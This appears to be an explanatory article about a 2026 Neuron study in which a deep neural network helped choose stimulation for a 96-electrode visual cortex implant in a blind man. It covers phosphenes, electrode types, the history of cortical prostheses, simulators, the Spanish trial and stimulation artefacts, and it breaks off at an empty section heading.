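# The AI-guided visual cortex implant tested in a blind man (Neuron, 2026)

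## How a visual cortex implant produces light, and what the study tested

A cortical visual prosthesis sends small electrical currents into the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes vision, so that a blind person sees light even though none enters the eye. On 7 August 2026, the journal *Neuron* published online a study of such an implant in a 27-year-old blind man. Researchers at UC Santa Barbara, ETH Zurich, the University of Zurich and Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, tested whether a deep neural network trained on his cortex's responses could help them choose the stimulation. According to UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026), the model's stimulation patterns reproduced the intended neural activity more accurately than the other approaches tested, and with less current. The neural activity recorded by the implant was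 also a better predictor of what the man saw than the electrical settings alone.

The researchers were trying to produce patterns of neural activity, not pictures. DeepTech's *仿生眼迎来AI时刻* (2026), a Chinese press account, describes what the man saw as spots, patches and simple shapes of light, still far from recognising objects or reading. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* compares the visual implant with implants for speech or for moving a cursor, which record brain activity and decode what the user intends. A visual implant must instead put information into the brain, so its designers need to know how a given current affects a given person's cortex.

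### From the retina to a map in the cortex

In a sighted person, light-sensitive cells in the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, turn light into neural signals. After some processing in the retina, ganglion cells send the signals along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain. Another bundle of fibres leads from there to the primary visual cortex, or V1. According to *The impact of synchronous versus asynchronous electrical stimulation in artificial vision*, which describes this path, a prosthesis is possible because many diseases that make the eye insensitive to light leave important parts of the path beyond the eye intact.

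When a current makes neurons in V1 fire, the person sees a phosphene, which is a spot, flash or shape of light that appears without light entering the eye. Its position depends on which neurons fired, because V1 contains a map of the visual field. Neighbouring patches of cortex handle neighbouring parts of the visual field, and each site responds to light from one small region, called its receptive field. Winawer and Parvizi (2016) found that the position of a phosphene matched the receptive field of the site they had stimulated.

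The map on the cortex swaps left and right, and up and down. When Brindley and Lewin (1968), in *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex*, stimulated the right hemisphere of a blind patient, the phosphenes appeared in the left half of the visual field. To make a person see a letter, researchers had to trace it on the cortex upside-down and backwards, according to Live Science's *Blind people could 'see' letters that scientists drew on their brains*. The centre of gaze is mapped towards the back of the head and the periphery further forward. Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, stimulated two electrodes in a blind man, one behind the other. The rear electrode produced a phosphene about 5 degrees to the right of centre, and the front one produced a phosphene about 13 degrees to the right.

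Researchers have to ask blind people what they see, because they can't measure a blind person's receptive fields with images on a screen. Beauchamp and colleagues had the participants keep one finger on a small tactile marker in the middle of a touchscreen and draw each phosphene relative to it with the other hand.

The position of a phosphene is only roughly predictable. With weak currents, Brindley and Lewin's patient saw phosphenes about where they were expected from maps that neurologists had worked out from soldiers' head wounds. Most electrodes produced a single very small white spot, though some produced several spots or a little cloud. Stronger currents added phosphenes at roughly the mirror image of the expected positions, flipped about the horizontal midline. One explanation, given in the review *Playing the electric light orchestra*, is that a strong current spreads from the upper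 part of V1 to the lower part, where the map covers the opposite half of the scene. The phosphenes also moved when the patient voluntarily moved their eyes, because the map records positions relative to the retina, not the room.

### Why bypass the eye altogether

A retinal prosthesis works at the start of the visual pathway, where it replaces the dead light-sensitive cells and stimulates the surviving cells behind them. It therefore needs a preserved inner retina and an intact optic nerve, as *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out. A cortical device needs neither, and V1 offers a larger area for electrodes than the inside of the eye.

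Retinal implants are well ahead of cortical ones. Zhou and colleagues describe a trial of PRIMA, a retinal implant now owned by the American company Science Corporation, in which 84% of participants could read letters, numbers or words at home. Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, reported in July that the company had received approval to start selling its implant in Europe. Cortical devices remain experimental, and a rival American system reached only its third recipient in October 2026, according to Laws (2026), in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*. Retinal implants are probably ahead partly because a device like PRIMA can still use whatever circuitry survives in the retina, along with the rest of the visual pathway. A cortical implant skips all of that processing, so its designers have to make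 up for it in the stimulation itself. The reason to develop cortical implants is that they could help people whom no retinal device can, such as those whose optic nerve has died.

### Electrodes on the cortex and electrodes in it

Surface electrodes lie on top of the cortex. They are typically millimetres across and need milliamperes of current. According to *Multichannel stimulation module as a tool for animal studies*, they are this large because a smaller contact carrying that much current would be more likely to split the water in the surrounding tissue. Penetrating electrodes are fine needles that end among the neurons, and a few tens of microamperes (millionths of an ampere) can be enough.

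Measurements in people also suggest that penetrating electrodes need much less current than surface electrodes. Beauchamp and colleagues used between 2 and 5.8 milliamperes per surface electrode to trace letters for two blind participants. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) reported a mean threshold of 66.8 microamperes in a blind woman with penetrating electrodes, where the threshold is the lowest current at which the person reliably reports a phosphene. That is about a thirtieth of the lowest surface figure, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the people and the pulses differed. A commentary published with the 2021 paper gives a more cautious estimate of a tenfold reduction.

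A large current activates a large volume of cortex, which blurs the phosphene and lets neighbouring electrodes interfere with each other. It can also provoke seizures, especially if many electrodes are active at once. Penetrating electrodes need less current, so they can sit much closer together. Fernández's group uses the Utah array, a small grid of needles 1.5 millimetres long and 0.4 millimetres apart. The electrodes on Orion, the surface implant that one of Beauchamp's participants had, are 3 to 4.2 millimetres apart. Needles also have an advantage in principle because most of V1 is hidden inside a fold, the calcarine sulcus, which electrodes on the exposed surface miss.

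However, a Utah array is about 4 millimetres wide, so it reaches only a small patch of the map. The Harvard researcher John Pezaris compares the view from a single array to blurry vision through a small tube. His comment appears in Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time* (2025), a set of expert reactions to an earlier study from Elche.

Needle electrodes can record neural activity as well as stimulate it, and the *Neuron* study depends on this. An electrode is a conductor, so it can carry current into the tissue or pick up the tiny voltages that neurons produce when they fire. The tip of a penetrating electrode is close enough to detect single neurons firing. But the stimulating current is far stronger than the neurons' signals and leaves an artefact, or false signal, in the recording. Researchers deal with this partly by cleaning the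 recording afterwards. They can also stimulate through one electrode, or a small cluster, and record from the surrounding ones, as the Elche group did in 2025 with two blind volunteers.

When an implant can only stimulate, the person's report on each trial is the sole evidence of what the current did. An array that also records measures activity at many points in the cortex after every pulse. The neural network in the 2026 study learned to predict these measurements.

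### From single spots to traced letters

*Development of visual Neuroprostheses* recounts how, in 1929, the German neurosurgeon Otfrid Foerster exposed the back of a patient's brain under local anaesthesia, stimulated it electrically and found that the patient saw points of light, called phosphenes. Brindley and Lewin later implanted an array of radio receivers, connected to electrodes on the surface of the cortex, in a 52-year-old blind patient. They could then produce phosphenes by radio signal, with no wire through the skin. The patient could easily distinguish the phosphenes produced by electrodes 2.4 millimetres apart. Stimulating through several electrodes at once produced simple, predictable patterns, and the researchers concluded that a useful prosthesis would be possible.

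William Dobelle's group in the United States reported phosphenes in two more blind patients in 1974. Two years later the group described a volunteer who could read a kind of visual braille, in which each letter is a learned pattern of phosphenes, at 30 characters a minute with 85% accuracy. Dobelle's implants used a connector through the skin, and *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness* cites later reports of system failures, infections and seizures. Penetrating electrodes followed in the 1990s. Schmidt, Bak and colleagues put 38 of them into the visual cortex of a woman who had been totally blind for 22 years, and 34 produced phosphenes (*Feasibility of a visual prosthesis for the blind*, 1996).

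Most of this work assumed that phosphenes are like pixels, and that enough of them in the right places would form an image. Beauchamp and colleagues tested this assumption in two blind people and three sighted people who had electrodes in place for epilepsy monitoring, and found that it failed. When the researchers stimulated five electrodes at once in one sighted participant, he saw two large phosphenes instead of five small ones. Stimulating a different set of five also produced two. Simultaneous stimulation did not produce a recognisable letter in any of the participants.

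The researchers instead drew each shape by stimulating electrodes one after another, in the order a pen would pass over them. Similarly, a person can't recognise a Z from several points pressed into the palm at once, but can if a finger traces it. To fill the gaps, the researchers used current steering, which passes current through two neighbouring electrodes at once so that the phosphene appears between them. In the blind man with phosphenes at 5 and 13 degrees, shifting the balance of current between the two electrodes moved the phosphene through three intermediate positions, at roughly 8, 10 and 11 degrees. When the current swept smoothly along a row of five electrodes, he said it was "like a line being drawn".

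Both blind participants could draw and name the letter-like shapes without training. One identified 14 of 15 presentations from a set of five shapes, and the other identified 37 of 40 from a set of four, about 93% in each case. The paper's best-known figure, 86 forms a minute, comes from a test with only two possible answers, a line going up or a line going down, in which the man was right 26 times out of 30. When he had three shapes to choose from, the researchers presented 30 a minute and he was 92% correct. That is about the speed of Dobelle's braille reader. The advance was that the participants saw the letter shapes directly and did not have to learn a code.

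It is less clear why tracing works. Beauchamp and colleagues suggest that it keeps phosphenes from merging, and also that it engages the brain's motion circuits, which then help to produce a form. The results of the first blind participant, a woman, favour the first explanation. She was right 14 times out of 15, even though her implant, an adapted epilepsy device, needed about two seconds per electrode, so she saw a slow succession of separate spots rather than a moving line.

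Fernández and colleagues object that tracing shows only one phosphene at a time, and that an object may move or change shape before the drawing is finished. Their own results also complicate the case against using phosphenes as pixels, because their participant could identify some letters and the boundaries of objects when several penetrating electrodes were active at once. Perhaps phosphenes merge mainly when the current is large, a possibility that Beauchamp and colleagues had raised. But in their commentary on the 2021 paper, members of the same team noted that patterned stimulation often fails to produce the expected percept with either type of electrode, so the smaller currents used with penetrating electrodes have not removed the problem.

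### Who could use such an implant

A candidate needs a visual cortex that still responds to stimulation and must have learned to see before going blind. UC Santa Barbara says the approach might eventually help people blinded by strokes, neurodegenerative diseases and brain injuries, whereas *Contemporary approaches to visual prostheses* says it suits every form of blindness except those caused by cortical injury or stroke. Both can be right if eligibility depends on where the damage is. A stroke that destroys the visual cortex leaves nothing to stimulate, but one that cuts the fibres leading to it may leave the cortex able to respond. The man in the *Neuron* study had lost his sight through a traumatic brain injury, and the implant still made him see phosphenes.

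Long blindness does not seem to prevent an implant from producing phosphenes either. Schmidt's participant had been blind for 22 years, and Fernández's had been without light perception for 16. But the cortex may reorganise in that time, which would make the phosphenes harder to map.

In Neuroscience News' *AI-Driven Brain Implant Brings “Two-Way” Artificial Vision Closer to Reality*, Eduardo Fernández, who leads the work in Elche, says that people born blind are not candidates "for now". He explains that their visual cortex never fully develops the ability to see and instead takes on other functions, such as language or a sense of space based on hearing and touch, so it would have no existing code for light and shape that a current could activate. His argument is based on how the brain develops. The implant experiments have not tested it, because the blind participants in the Schmidt, Beauchamp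 and Fernández studies had all lost their sight as adults.

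## Why the same stimulation does not always produce the same phosphene

The simplest way to run a visual prosthesis is to treat each electrode as a pixel. A computer shrinks the camera image to one pixel per electrode, and the brighter the pixel, the more current its electrode delivers. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) call this the naïve encoder and describe it as the traditional approach.

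Phosphenes can work as pixels only if each electrode produces one dot in a known place and the same current produces the same brightness everywhere. The dots must also add up when several electrodes are active, and none of this can change from one trial or month to the next. Michael Beyeler, who co-supervised the *Neuron* study, told UC Santa Barbara that engineers naturally want to think of phosphenes as pixels, but that electrodes interact and neural responses fluctuate.

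In the blind woman whom Fernández and colleagues studied in 2021, all the phosphenes fell within the small region that the array's location predicted, but when the researchers stimulated the electrodes of one column individually, the phosphenes did not form a line. Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues argue in *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses* that neither simple current spread nor the known layout of the visual map in the cortex explains this. The current may excite passing nerve fibres and so activate cortex some distance away, or the map may be more scattered in blind people.

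They also suggest that the woman may not have been able to report the positions precisely, and they want researchers to rule this out first. Phosphenes move with the eyes, and a blind person has no visible target to help keep the eyes still. Whatever the cause, scattered positions are probably the easiest failure to fix, because software can look up where each electrode's phosphene appears.

### Differences between electrodes

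In the same woman, thresholds ranged from 7 to 128 microamperes, and eight of the 96 electrodes never reliably produced a phosphene. A fixed current of 60 microamperes would therefore have been below threshold on some electrodes and far above it on others.

The phosphenes also differed in size from one electrode to another. The woman rated them from 0.5 to 3.5 on a scale of 0 to 5. More current made a phosphene brighter but did not significantly change its size. Software could compensate for an electrode's high threshold by raising its current, but it could not easily shrink a large phosphene.

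### Electrodes stimulated together

Even if researchers correct for all these differences one electrode at a time, the corrections may fail when two electrodes are active at once. Fernández and colleagues stimulated 50 pairs, ten times each, and in 76.4% of the stimulations the woman saw one phosphene, larger than either electrode produced alone. Widely separated pairs were more likely to produce two, though neighbours 0.4 millimetres apart occasionally did too. Groups of four adjacent electrodes also needed 28% less current per electrode than single ones, so a current that is right for one electrode alone may be too strong in a group.

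The effects of stimulating larger groups of electrodes were harder to predict. A ring of electrodes could produce an O, but four adjacent electrodes produced three dots, and one combination of two separate clusters unexpectedly produced an L. Many patterns the researchers designed as letters did not look like letters to her.

The most systematic measurements come from surface electrodes. Bosking, Oswalt and colleagues stimulated pairs of electrodes in 11 sighted epilepsy patients (*Percepts evoked by multi-electrode stimulation of human visual cortex*, 2022). Of 232 pairs, 156 produced two phosphenes, 74 produced one and 2 produced three. Electrodes less than about 4 millimetres apart tended to produce one. This fits a simple model in which each current activates a patch of cortex, and overlapping patches produce a single phosphene.

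Other results did not fit the model. Some pairs of electrodes produced only one phosphene, near the position expected for one of the electrodes, although the electrodes were 13 millimetres apart on average. Bosking and colleagues suggest that the other phosphene was apparently missing because the two may have differed in brightness, or because the patients did not spread their attention evenly. In one patient, the pairs that did produce two phosphenes made them about 30% smaller and farther apart when the electrodes were active together, with an average separation of 7.8 degrees, compared with 5.5 degrees when the researchers tested each electrode alone.

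With three electrodes, the phosphenes kept roughly the same arrangement from trial to trial, but the whole arrangement shifted, usually by less than 2 degrees and sometimes by as much as 5. It could also rotate, on some trials by 15 to 45 degrees. Small eye movements probably explain part of this. The patients could usually tell one set of phosphenes from another, but they saw up to three separate spots rather than a coherent shape such as a triangle.

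Studies of blind people with Orion, the 60-electrode surface implant, suggest the same. Fernández and colleagues write that its phosphenes typically merged into larger ones when several electrodes were active. *Axonal stimulation affects the linear summation of single-point perception* cites a finding that Orion users' percepts were smaller and simpler than the predicted combination of single phosphenes. These descriptions are compatible because a merged phosphene can be larger than any of its parts but smaller than their sum.

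However, the new data in that paper are a counterexample. In three users of the Argus II retinal implant, adding the shapes seen when each of two electrodes was active alone predicted fairly well what the person saw when both were active. So the pixel assumption may fail worse in the cortex than in the retina. This may be because neurons in the visual cortex excite and inhibit each other over long distances, which Bosking and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation for their own results.

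Stimulating electrodes one after another makes their phosphenes less likely to merge. When Fernández and colleagues left more than 250 milliseconds between stimulating two neighbouring electrodes, the woman saw two distinct phosphenes 90% of the time. But the electrodes can still affect each other. *Sequence of visual cortex stimulation affects phosphene brightness in blind subjects* (Armenta Salas, Bell and colleagues, 2022) reports, from tests with three Orion users, that the order of stimulation changes how bright the phosphenes look.

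### The state of the brain before the pulse

A single electrode with fixed settings can produce a phosphene on one trial and nothing on the next. The chance of seeing one rises gradually with the current, and Fernández and colleagues set the threshold at the current their participant detected half the time. She still missed 53 of 1,000 trials with currents above threshold, and she reported a phosphene on 23 of 500 trials with no current.

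In one recording, the researchers stimulated one electrode ten times with the same settings, at 78 microamperes once every two seconds, and the woman saw a phosphene only on the last four. According to the commentary by Beauchamp and colleagues, the early stimulations in such a sequence evoked a small increase in neural activity, while the later ones evoked a larger increase along with a phosphene.

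This suggests that the response depends on the brain's state just before the pulse, but it does not isolate the cause. The woman's attention may have shifted, or the earlier pulses may have made the neurons more excitable. A better test would compare the resting activity before many stimulations that produced a phosphene and many that did not. The network in the *Neuron* study receives the resting activity as an input, so it can account for such differences if they matter.

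Beauchamp and colleagues concluded that prostheses may need a closed loop, in which the device adjusts its stimulation to the activity it records. A year later, *Toward a personalized closed-loop stimulation of the visual cortex* (Grani, Soto-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) still described existing approaches as mainly one-way.

### Drift over months and differences between people

Thresholds also drift. In the 2021 participant, the mean threshold rose from 64.8 to 80.4 microamperes over the last four months. Fernández and colleagues report this as 19.4% and call the thresholds relatively stable, but the rise is 24% of the starting value. Bosking and colleagues typically set their currents about 20% above threshold. With that margin, a current chosen at the start of the four months would, on average, have ended slightly below threshold.

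Positions seem to be steadier. The woman's phosphenes moved by less than half a degree between sessions, though that is not trivial when they all lie within a few degrees of each other. *Phosphene perceptions and safety of chronic visual cortex stimulation* (2020) followed a blind person with eight surface contacts through 41 sessions over 19 months, and Zhou and colleagues describe the phosphenes as highly consistent throughout. A surface contact activates far more neurons than a needle, so small changes in the tissue may have less effect on the phosphenes it produces.

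The recordings also vary. The number of electrodes that picked up neural activity in the 2021 participant changed from day to day, and some electrodes recorded reliable signals only about 65% of the time. A method that relies on recordings has to handle both this variation and changes in the response to stimulation.

Results from one person may not carry over to another. Most people describe round phosphenes, but *Playing the electric light orchestra* cites patients who saw elongated ones, "like half a matchstick at arm's length". Some saw no colour, while others saw vivid reds, blues or greens. It is hard to tell how much of this variation comes from differences between people, because the studies also used different electrode locations and stimulation methods. Pezaris notes that the current needed for a phosphene also varies between individuals, and that findings from one or two participants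 may need adjusting for others.

### What phosphene simulators model

Few people have cortical implants, so researchers often test ideas on simulators, programs that turn stimulation settings into a picture of what an implant user might see. Sighted volunteers can try to read or find their way with the simulated vision. The crudest simulators draw a round dot of the same size for every electrode. Fine (2024) calls them "scoreboard" models, after the lights on a football scoreboard, and considers them misleading.

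A more realistic simulator for the cortex comes from van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues (2024), in *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation for the differentiable optimization*. It first estimates the diameter of the activated patch of cortex, in millimetres, as

D = 2√(I/K),

where I is the current in microamperes and K is a constant, 675 microamperes per square millimetre. It then divides D by the cortical magnification, which is the number of millimetres of cortex devoted to each degree of the visual field. A current of 67 microamperes activates a patch about 0.63 millimetres across. With the simulator's default map, this produces a phosphene about 0.1 degrees wide when it lies 2 degrees from the centre of gaze, and about 0.4 degrees wide at 10 degrees, because the periphery gets less cortex per degree.

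Brightness takes more steps:

1. The simulator subtracts 23.9 microamperes from the current, as the part that has no effect. It also subtracts a "memory" term that grows with recent stimulation.
2. It multiplies the remainder by the fraction of the time that the current is on, which is the pulse width times the pulse frequency.
3. It adds up this effective current over time into a quantity called activation, which decays with a time constant of about a tenth of a second.
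4. If the activation reaches the electrode's threshold, a phosphene appears, and its brightness follows an S-shaped curve as the activation rises.

The simulator draws each electrode's threshold at random from a normal distribution. The model closely reproduced the brightness ratings of Fernández's participant (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the researchers had fitted it to those same ratings. It also predicted how often she detected a phosphene at stimulation settings left out of the fitting, with an average R² of 0.84.

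These are good fits, but mostly to one person's data. The memory term comes from Schmidt's participant, whose phosphenes dimmed with repeated stimulation, whereas Fernández's participant noticed no significant dimming over 30 stimulations. The simulated user therefore combines data from two people who differed on this point. The size formula also makes every phosphene grow with the current, which Fernández's participant did not report. The simulator produced no phosphenes at 20 microamperes or below, although her most sensitive electrode had a threshold of 7 microamperes.

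The simulator keeps thresholds fixed once a simulation starts, unless the user changes them, so it leaves out drift. It also has no term for attention or the brain's resting activity. By default, it treats the electrodes as independent and adds up their phosphenes. Van der Grinten and colleagues say that independence seems to hold for penetrating electrodes more than 1 millimetre apart, but an electrode in the middle of a Utah array has 20 others within that distance. The simulator's formula gives a patch of activated cortex 0.63 millimetres wide at a typical threshold current, so neighbouring patches would overlap on this array, where the electrodes are 0.4 millimetres apart.

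Omissions like these matter more when researchers use a simulator to train a neural network, because the network optimises for the simulator rather than a brain. When van der Grinten and colleagues let a network choose currents freely, it used more than 2,000 microamperes for bright parts of an image, so they had to cap the current at 128. When they added a simple leak of current between electrodes, the network activated neighbouring electrodes more often, apparently because it had learned to use the leak. If electrodes interact differently in a real brain, such a strategy could fail in a patient.

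Other simulators have similar gaps. In *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025), every electrode had the same response, and the brightness curve came from one implant recipient. *Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) used a retinal simulator that does not assume independent pixels but leaves out fading and persistence.

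### Why researchers cannot test every setting

The alternative to a model is to try each setting and ask the person what they see. With 96 electrodes and 10 levels of current, there are 960 settings for single electrodes. Testing them all is manageable. Fernández and colleagues once ran 1,500 detection trials in four days, and at that pace 960 trials would take less than three days.

The 96 electrodes form 96 × 95 / 2 = 4,560 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of current, which makes 456,000 settings. Testing each setting once at the same pace would take more than three years of daily sessions. Sets of three electrodes would add almost 143 million settings. Each setting would also need more than one trial, because the same setting can succeed on one trial and fail on the next, and the thresholds would drift in the meantime.

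The time available is much shorter, because the Elche implants stay in for about six months. The 2021 participant needed two months of almost daily sessions before she could reliably tell the phosphenes that the implant produced from the spontaneous ones that many blind people see. Newer implants have even more pairs to test. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* describes two blind men with 400 and 512 penetrating electrodes, and 512 electrodes form 130,816 pairs. Researchers could skip the pairs that don't interact, but they would first need a reliable rule for identifying them.

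One way to shorten the search is to assume a model of the phosphenes and ask the person only enough questions to tune it. Schoinas and colleagues tried this with 17 sighted students viewing simulated retinal phosphenes on a monitor. The model had 13 parameters that differed between users, and each student tuned them by choosing the better of two images 60 times. Afterwards, 16 of the 17 preferred the tuned images to those from either the naïve encoder or an untuned network. The method still worked when the assumed thresholds were wrong by up to 300%. But the simulated phosphenes followed the same kind of model that the students were tuning, so the experiment did not test what happens when the model is wrong. It may well be wrong for interacting electrodes in the cortex.

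Pezaris considers calibration by patient report an unreasonable burden for an implant with thousands of electrodes. If the array can also record neural activity, those recordings can replace some of the patient's reports. The Elche group already used neural recordings to estimate thresholds in 2025.

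## The participant, the implant and the experiments in Spain

According to UC Santa Barbara, the man in the *Neuron* study received his implant, a 96-channel array, at Hospital IMED Elche in 2024. Members of Michael Beyeler's laboratory travelled to Spain and ran the experiments in Eduardo Fernández's laboratory at Miguel Hernández University. The plan was to remove the array after six months, and DeepTech reports that surgeons did so.

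The study's joint first authors are Jacob Granley of UC Santa Barbara, Pehuén Moure of ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich, and Fabrizio Grani of Miguel Hernández University. Beyeler, Fernández and Shih-Chii Liu of the two Zurich universities supervised them. The Elche group provided the implant, the participant and the laboratory. Beyeler's group brought computational methods it had been developing with a five-year, $2 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health. UC Santa Barbara does not say which parts of the model came from Zurich. The Elche group had used this kind of array for years, so the new element was the software that chose the currents.

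### A clinical trial with five places

UC Santa Barbara describes the experiments as part of a feasibility trial in Spain but gives no registration number. The trial is almost certainly CORTIVIS (NCT02983370), because Fernández runs it at the same hospital and university and its participants also take part for up to six months. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Development of a Cortical Visual Neuroprosthesis for the Blind*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a pilot study testing whether penetrating electrodes can give profoundly blind people a limited but useful sense of vision. The trial has places for five people, all of whom receive the implant, and no control group.

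Participants must be between 18 and 70, in excellent general health, and have had at least 12 years of useful sight. The trial excludes anyone with a history of stroke, so it can't test whether the implant helps people blinded by stroke. The trial's description lists stroke among the causes of blindness that a cortical implant might one day treat, and UC Santa Barbara also hopes for this use.

The trial is progressing slowly. DataLookout's *Development of a Cortical Visual Neuroprosthesis for the Blind*, which tracks changes to the registry entry, gives a start date of October 2019 and an estimated completion date of October 2028. The trial was still recruiting in May 2026.

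Fernández and colleagues described the operation on the first participant, and *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same procedure in a later participant. Before surgery, the researchers held a magnetic coil against the participant's head to make small currents flow in the cortex underneath. If the participant saw phosphenes, the cortex could still respond, and the coil's position helped the team decide where to put the array. They chose a site near the rearmost point of the brain, on the border between V1 and the next visual area, V2. The site is easy for surgeons to reach and avoids the large blood vessels in the calcarine sulcus.

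The surgeons opened a small window in the skull, drove the needles into the cortex with an air-powered inserter, and screwed an external connector to the skull. In the first participant, the screws came loose after three months, and the team had to refit the connector under local anaesthetic. Removing the array required opening the skull again. The researchers told both participants to expect no benefit, because the purpose was to gain knowledge for a future prosthesis.

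### One stimulation, from resting activity to report

Each trial in the *Neuron* study began with a recording of the man's resting activity. The researchers then sent current through a chosen set of electrodes and recorded the activity this evoked. Finally, the man said whether he had seen a phosphene and, in some experiments, described its shape, size, brightness and colour.

The first three steps provide the neural network's training data. The resting activity and the stimulation pattern are the inputs, and the researchers compare the network's prediction with the evoked activity. They use the man's report separately from training, to test whether the recorded activity is related to what he saw.

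In the first participant, Fernández and colleagues passed current between the chosen electrodes and a platinum wire under the brain's outer membrane, near the array. Each stimulation was a train of 50 pulses at 300 pulses a second, lasting about a sixth of a second. Each pulse had two phases of 170 microseconds, with the current reversed in the second phase to take back the charge delivered in the first. The researchers chose these settings because they reliably produced phosphenes with little current. Alfaro and colleagues used the same pulse length and frequency.

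The first participant heard a tone during each stimulation. In the threshold tests, about one trial in ten was a sham, with no current. Shams help to rule out spontaneous phosphenes, which the surgery can make more frequent. In the first days after her operation, the woman saw a spontaneous phosphene every 5 to 10 seconds. After six weeks the rate had fallen to one every 30 to 60 seconds, and after 12 weeks she reported them only occasionally.

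Researchers had previously chosen the stimulation settings mostly from participants' reports of what they saw. *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a review, summarises a 2023 paper by Rocca and colleagues, who adjusted the stimulation this way for three blind volunteers with Utah arrays, without feedback from the recordings.

### Stimulation artefacts

The third step, recording the evoked activity, is technically the hardest, because of the artefact that the stimulating current leaves. Figures from the first participant give an idea of its size. Her electrodes had an average impedance, or resistance to alternating current, of 47 kilohms. At her mean threshold, the voltage at a stimulating electrode was therefore roughly

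66.8 microamperes × 47 kilohms ≈ 3.1 volts.

The neural signals on most of her working electrodes were about 60 microvolts, some 50,000 times smaller.

Recording from other electrodes helps, but not enough. The voltage V at a distance r from a small source of current in uniform tissue is approximately

V = ρI / (4πr),

where I is the current and ρ is the resistivity of the tissue, about 3 ohm-metres for the brain's grey matter. At the nearest neighbour, 0.4 millimetres away, this gives 40 millivolts. At 4 millimetres, roughly the width of the array, it gives 4 millivolts, which is still more than 60 times the neural signal. Because the voltage falls only in proportion to distance, the artefact reaches every electrode on the array. It can also outlast the pulse, since the recording amplifier needs time to recover from the overload.

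Timing helps more, because in some tests with the first participant, trains of a sixth of a second came one or two seconds apart, leaving long stretches without current. Fernández and colleagues could even record the response from the same electrode they had just stimulated.

They removed the remaining artefacts with independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals. It treats the recordings from all the electrodes, x, as a mixture of unknown sources, s:

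x = As,

where the matrix A holds the strength of each source at each electrode. The algorithm looks for the set of sources that are statistically as independent of each other as possible. An artefact hits all the electrodes at the same instant and with a characteristic pattern of strengths, so it tends to end up in a source of its own. The researchers can set that source to zero and rebuild the recordings from the others. The method can't recover neural signals from moments when the amplifier was overloaded, though. It may also delete part of a real response that always follows the pulse at the same interval, because the response and the artefact are then not independent.

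Leftover artefacts are a particular danger when researchers train a neural network. The size of an artefact depends on the currents, which are among the network's inputs, so a network could get an excellent score by predicting the artefact while learning little about the neurons. UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech do not say how the researchers cleaned the recordings in the *Neuron* study. However, the recordings are unlikely to have been mostly artefact, because they predicted what the man saw better than the stimulation settings did. The settings largely determine the artefact, so it would have added little to what they already predicted.

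### 6,302 stimulations in 26 days

DeepTech reports that the researchers collected data on 26 days over about four months. They recorded the activity evoked by 5,818 random stimulations and 484 structured stimulations with several electrodes. DeepTech does not explain what the structure was.

Random patterns are useful for training because they activate each electrode in many different combinations, which separates its effects from those of the others. If two electrodes were always active together, the data would not show which one had caused a response. But a prosthesis would have to produce lines and outlines, so data on structured stimulation are also needed.

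The total would cover less than 1.4% of the 456,000 settings for pairs in the earlier example, so the network can be useful only if it predicts responses to patterns it was not trained on.

This much data can be collected quickly. In one test on the first participant, stimulations came four seconds apart, and at that pace 242 of them would take about 16 minutes. Her own programme was far heavier, usually five days a week in one or two sessions of up to four hours each. The researchers put the total at about 540 hours of stimulation.

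### What the first participant could see

The Elche group's 2021 paper remains the fullest account of what a person sees with this array. Its participant was a 57-year-old woman whose optic nerves had been damaged by a toxic substance. To find each electrode's threshold, the researchers started at 1 microampere and doubled the current until she saw something. They then tried currents between the last she had missed and the first she had seen. They could test the whole array in 20 to 30 minutes.

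The search stopped at 128 microamperes, so the eight electrodes that never reliably produced a phosphene might have worked with more current. The mean of 66.8 microamperes appears to exclude them, and if so, it slightly understates the current a typical electrode on the array needs.

Stimulating four neighbouring electrodes together lowered the threshold to 48 microamperes per electrode. The total current entering the cortex was still higher, at 192 microamperes, nearly three times the threshold of a single electrode stimulated alone.

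The researchers tried to produce letters using up to 16 electrodes, the most that the stimulator could drive at once, and the woman spontaneously named some of the letters. In formal tests, she chose between two options, such as L or C, and was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. She told a horizontal line from a vertical one in 81.4% of trials overall and in every trial by the later sessions. Across 400 trials with a large O and a small o, she also improved until she made no mistakes.

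These scores show that she could tell the patterns apart, but not that she could read letters. Someone choosing between two known patterns can learn to use any difference between them, such as size or brightness. Her unprompted descriptions of the two circles as a "big O" and a "small o" are better evidence that she saw letters. But the researchers could not produce the whole alphabet.

Near the end of the six months, Fernández and colleagues connected the implant to a camera on a pair of glasses. A white square appeared in one of four places on a screen, and the woman pointed to it correctly in all 150 trials. Her average time fell from 8.6 to 5.4 seconds after two days of training. She searched by moving her head, so she may have needed only to notice when the light appeared, not to see a square. Noticing the light could still be useful for finding a window or a doorway.

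The recordings from her array were harder to interpret. Stimulation usually made the surrounding neurons fire more, and when it did, she saw something about three-quarters of the time. But in 16% of the trials with several electrodes, she reported a weak phosphene even though activity fell at all the stimulated sites. A rule such as "more firing means a phosphene" would therefore often be wrong, which is a reason to look at the pattern of activity across the whole array, as the *Neuron* study did.

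### The volunteer who regained some natural sight

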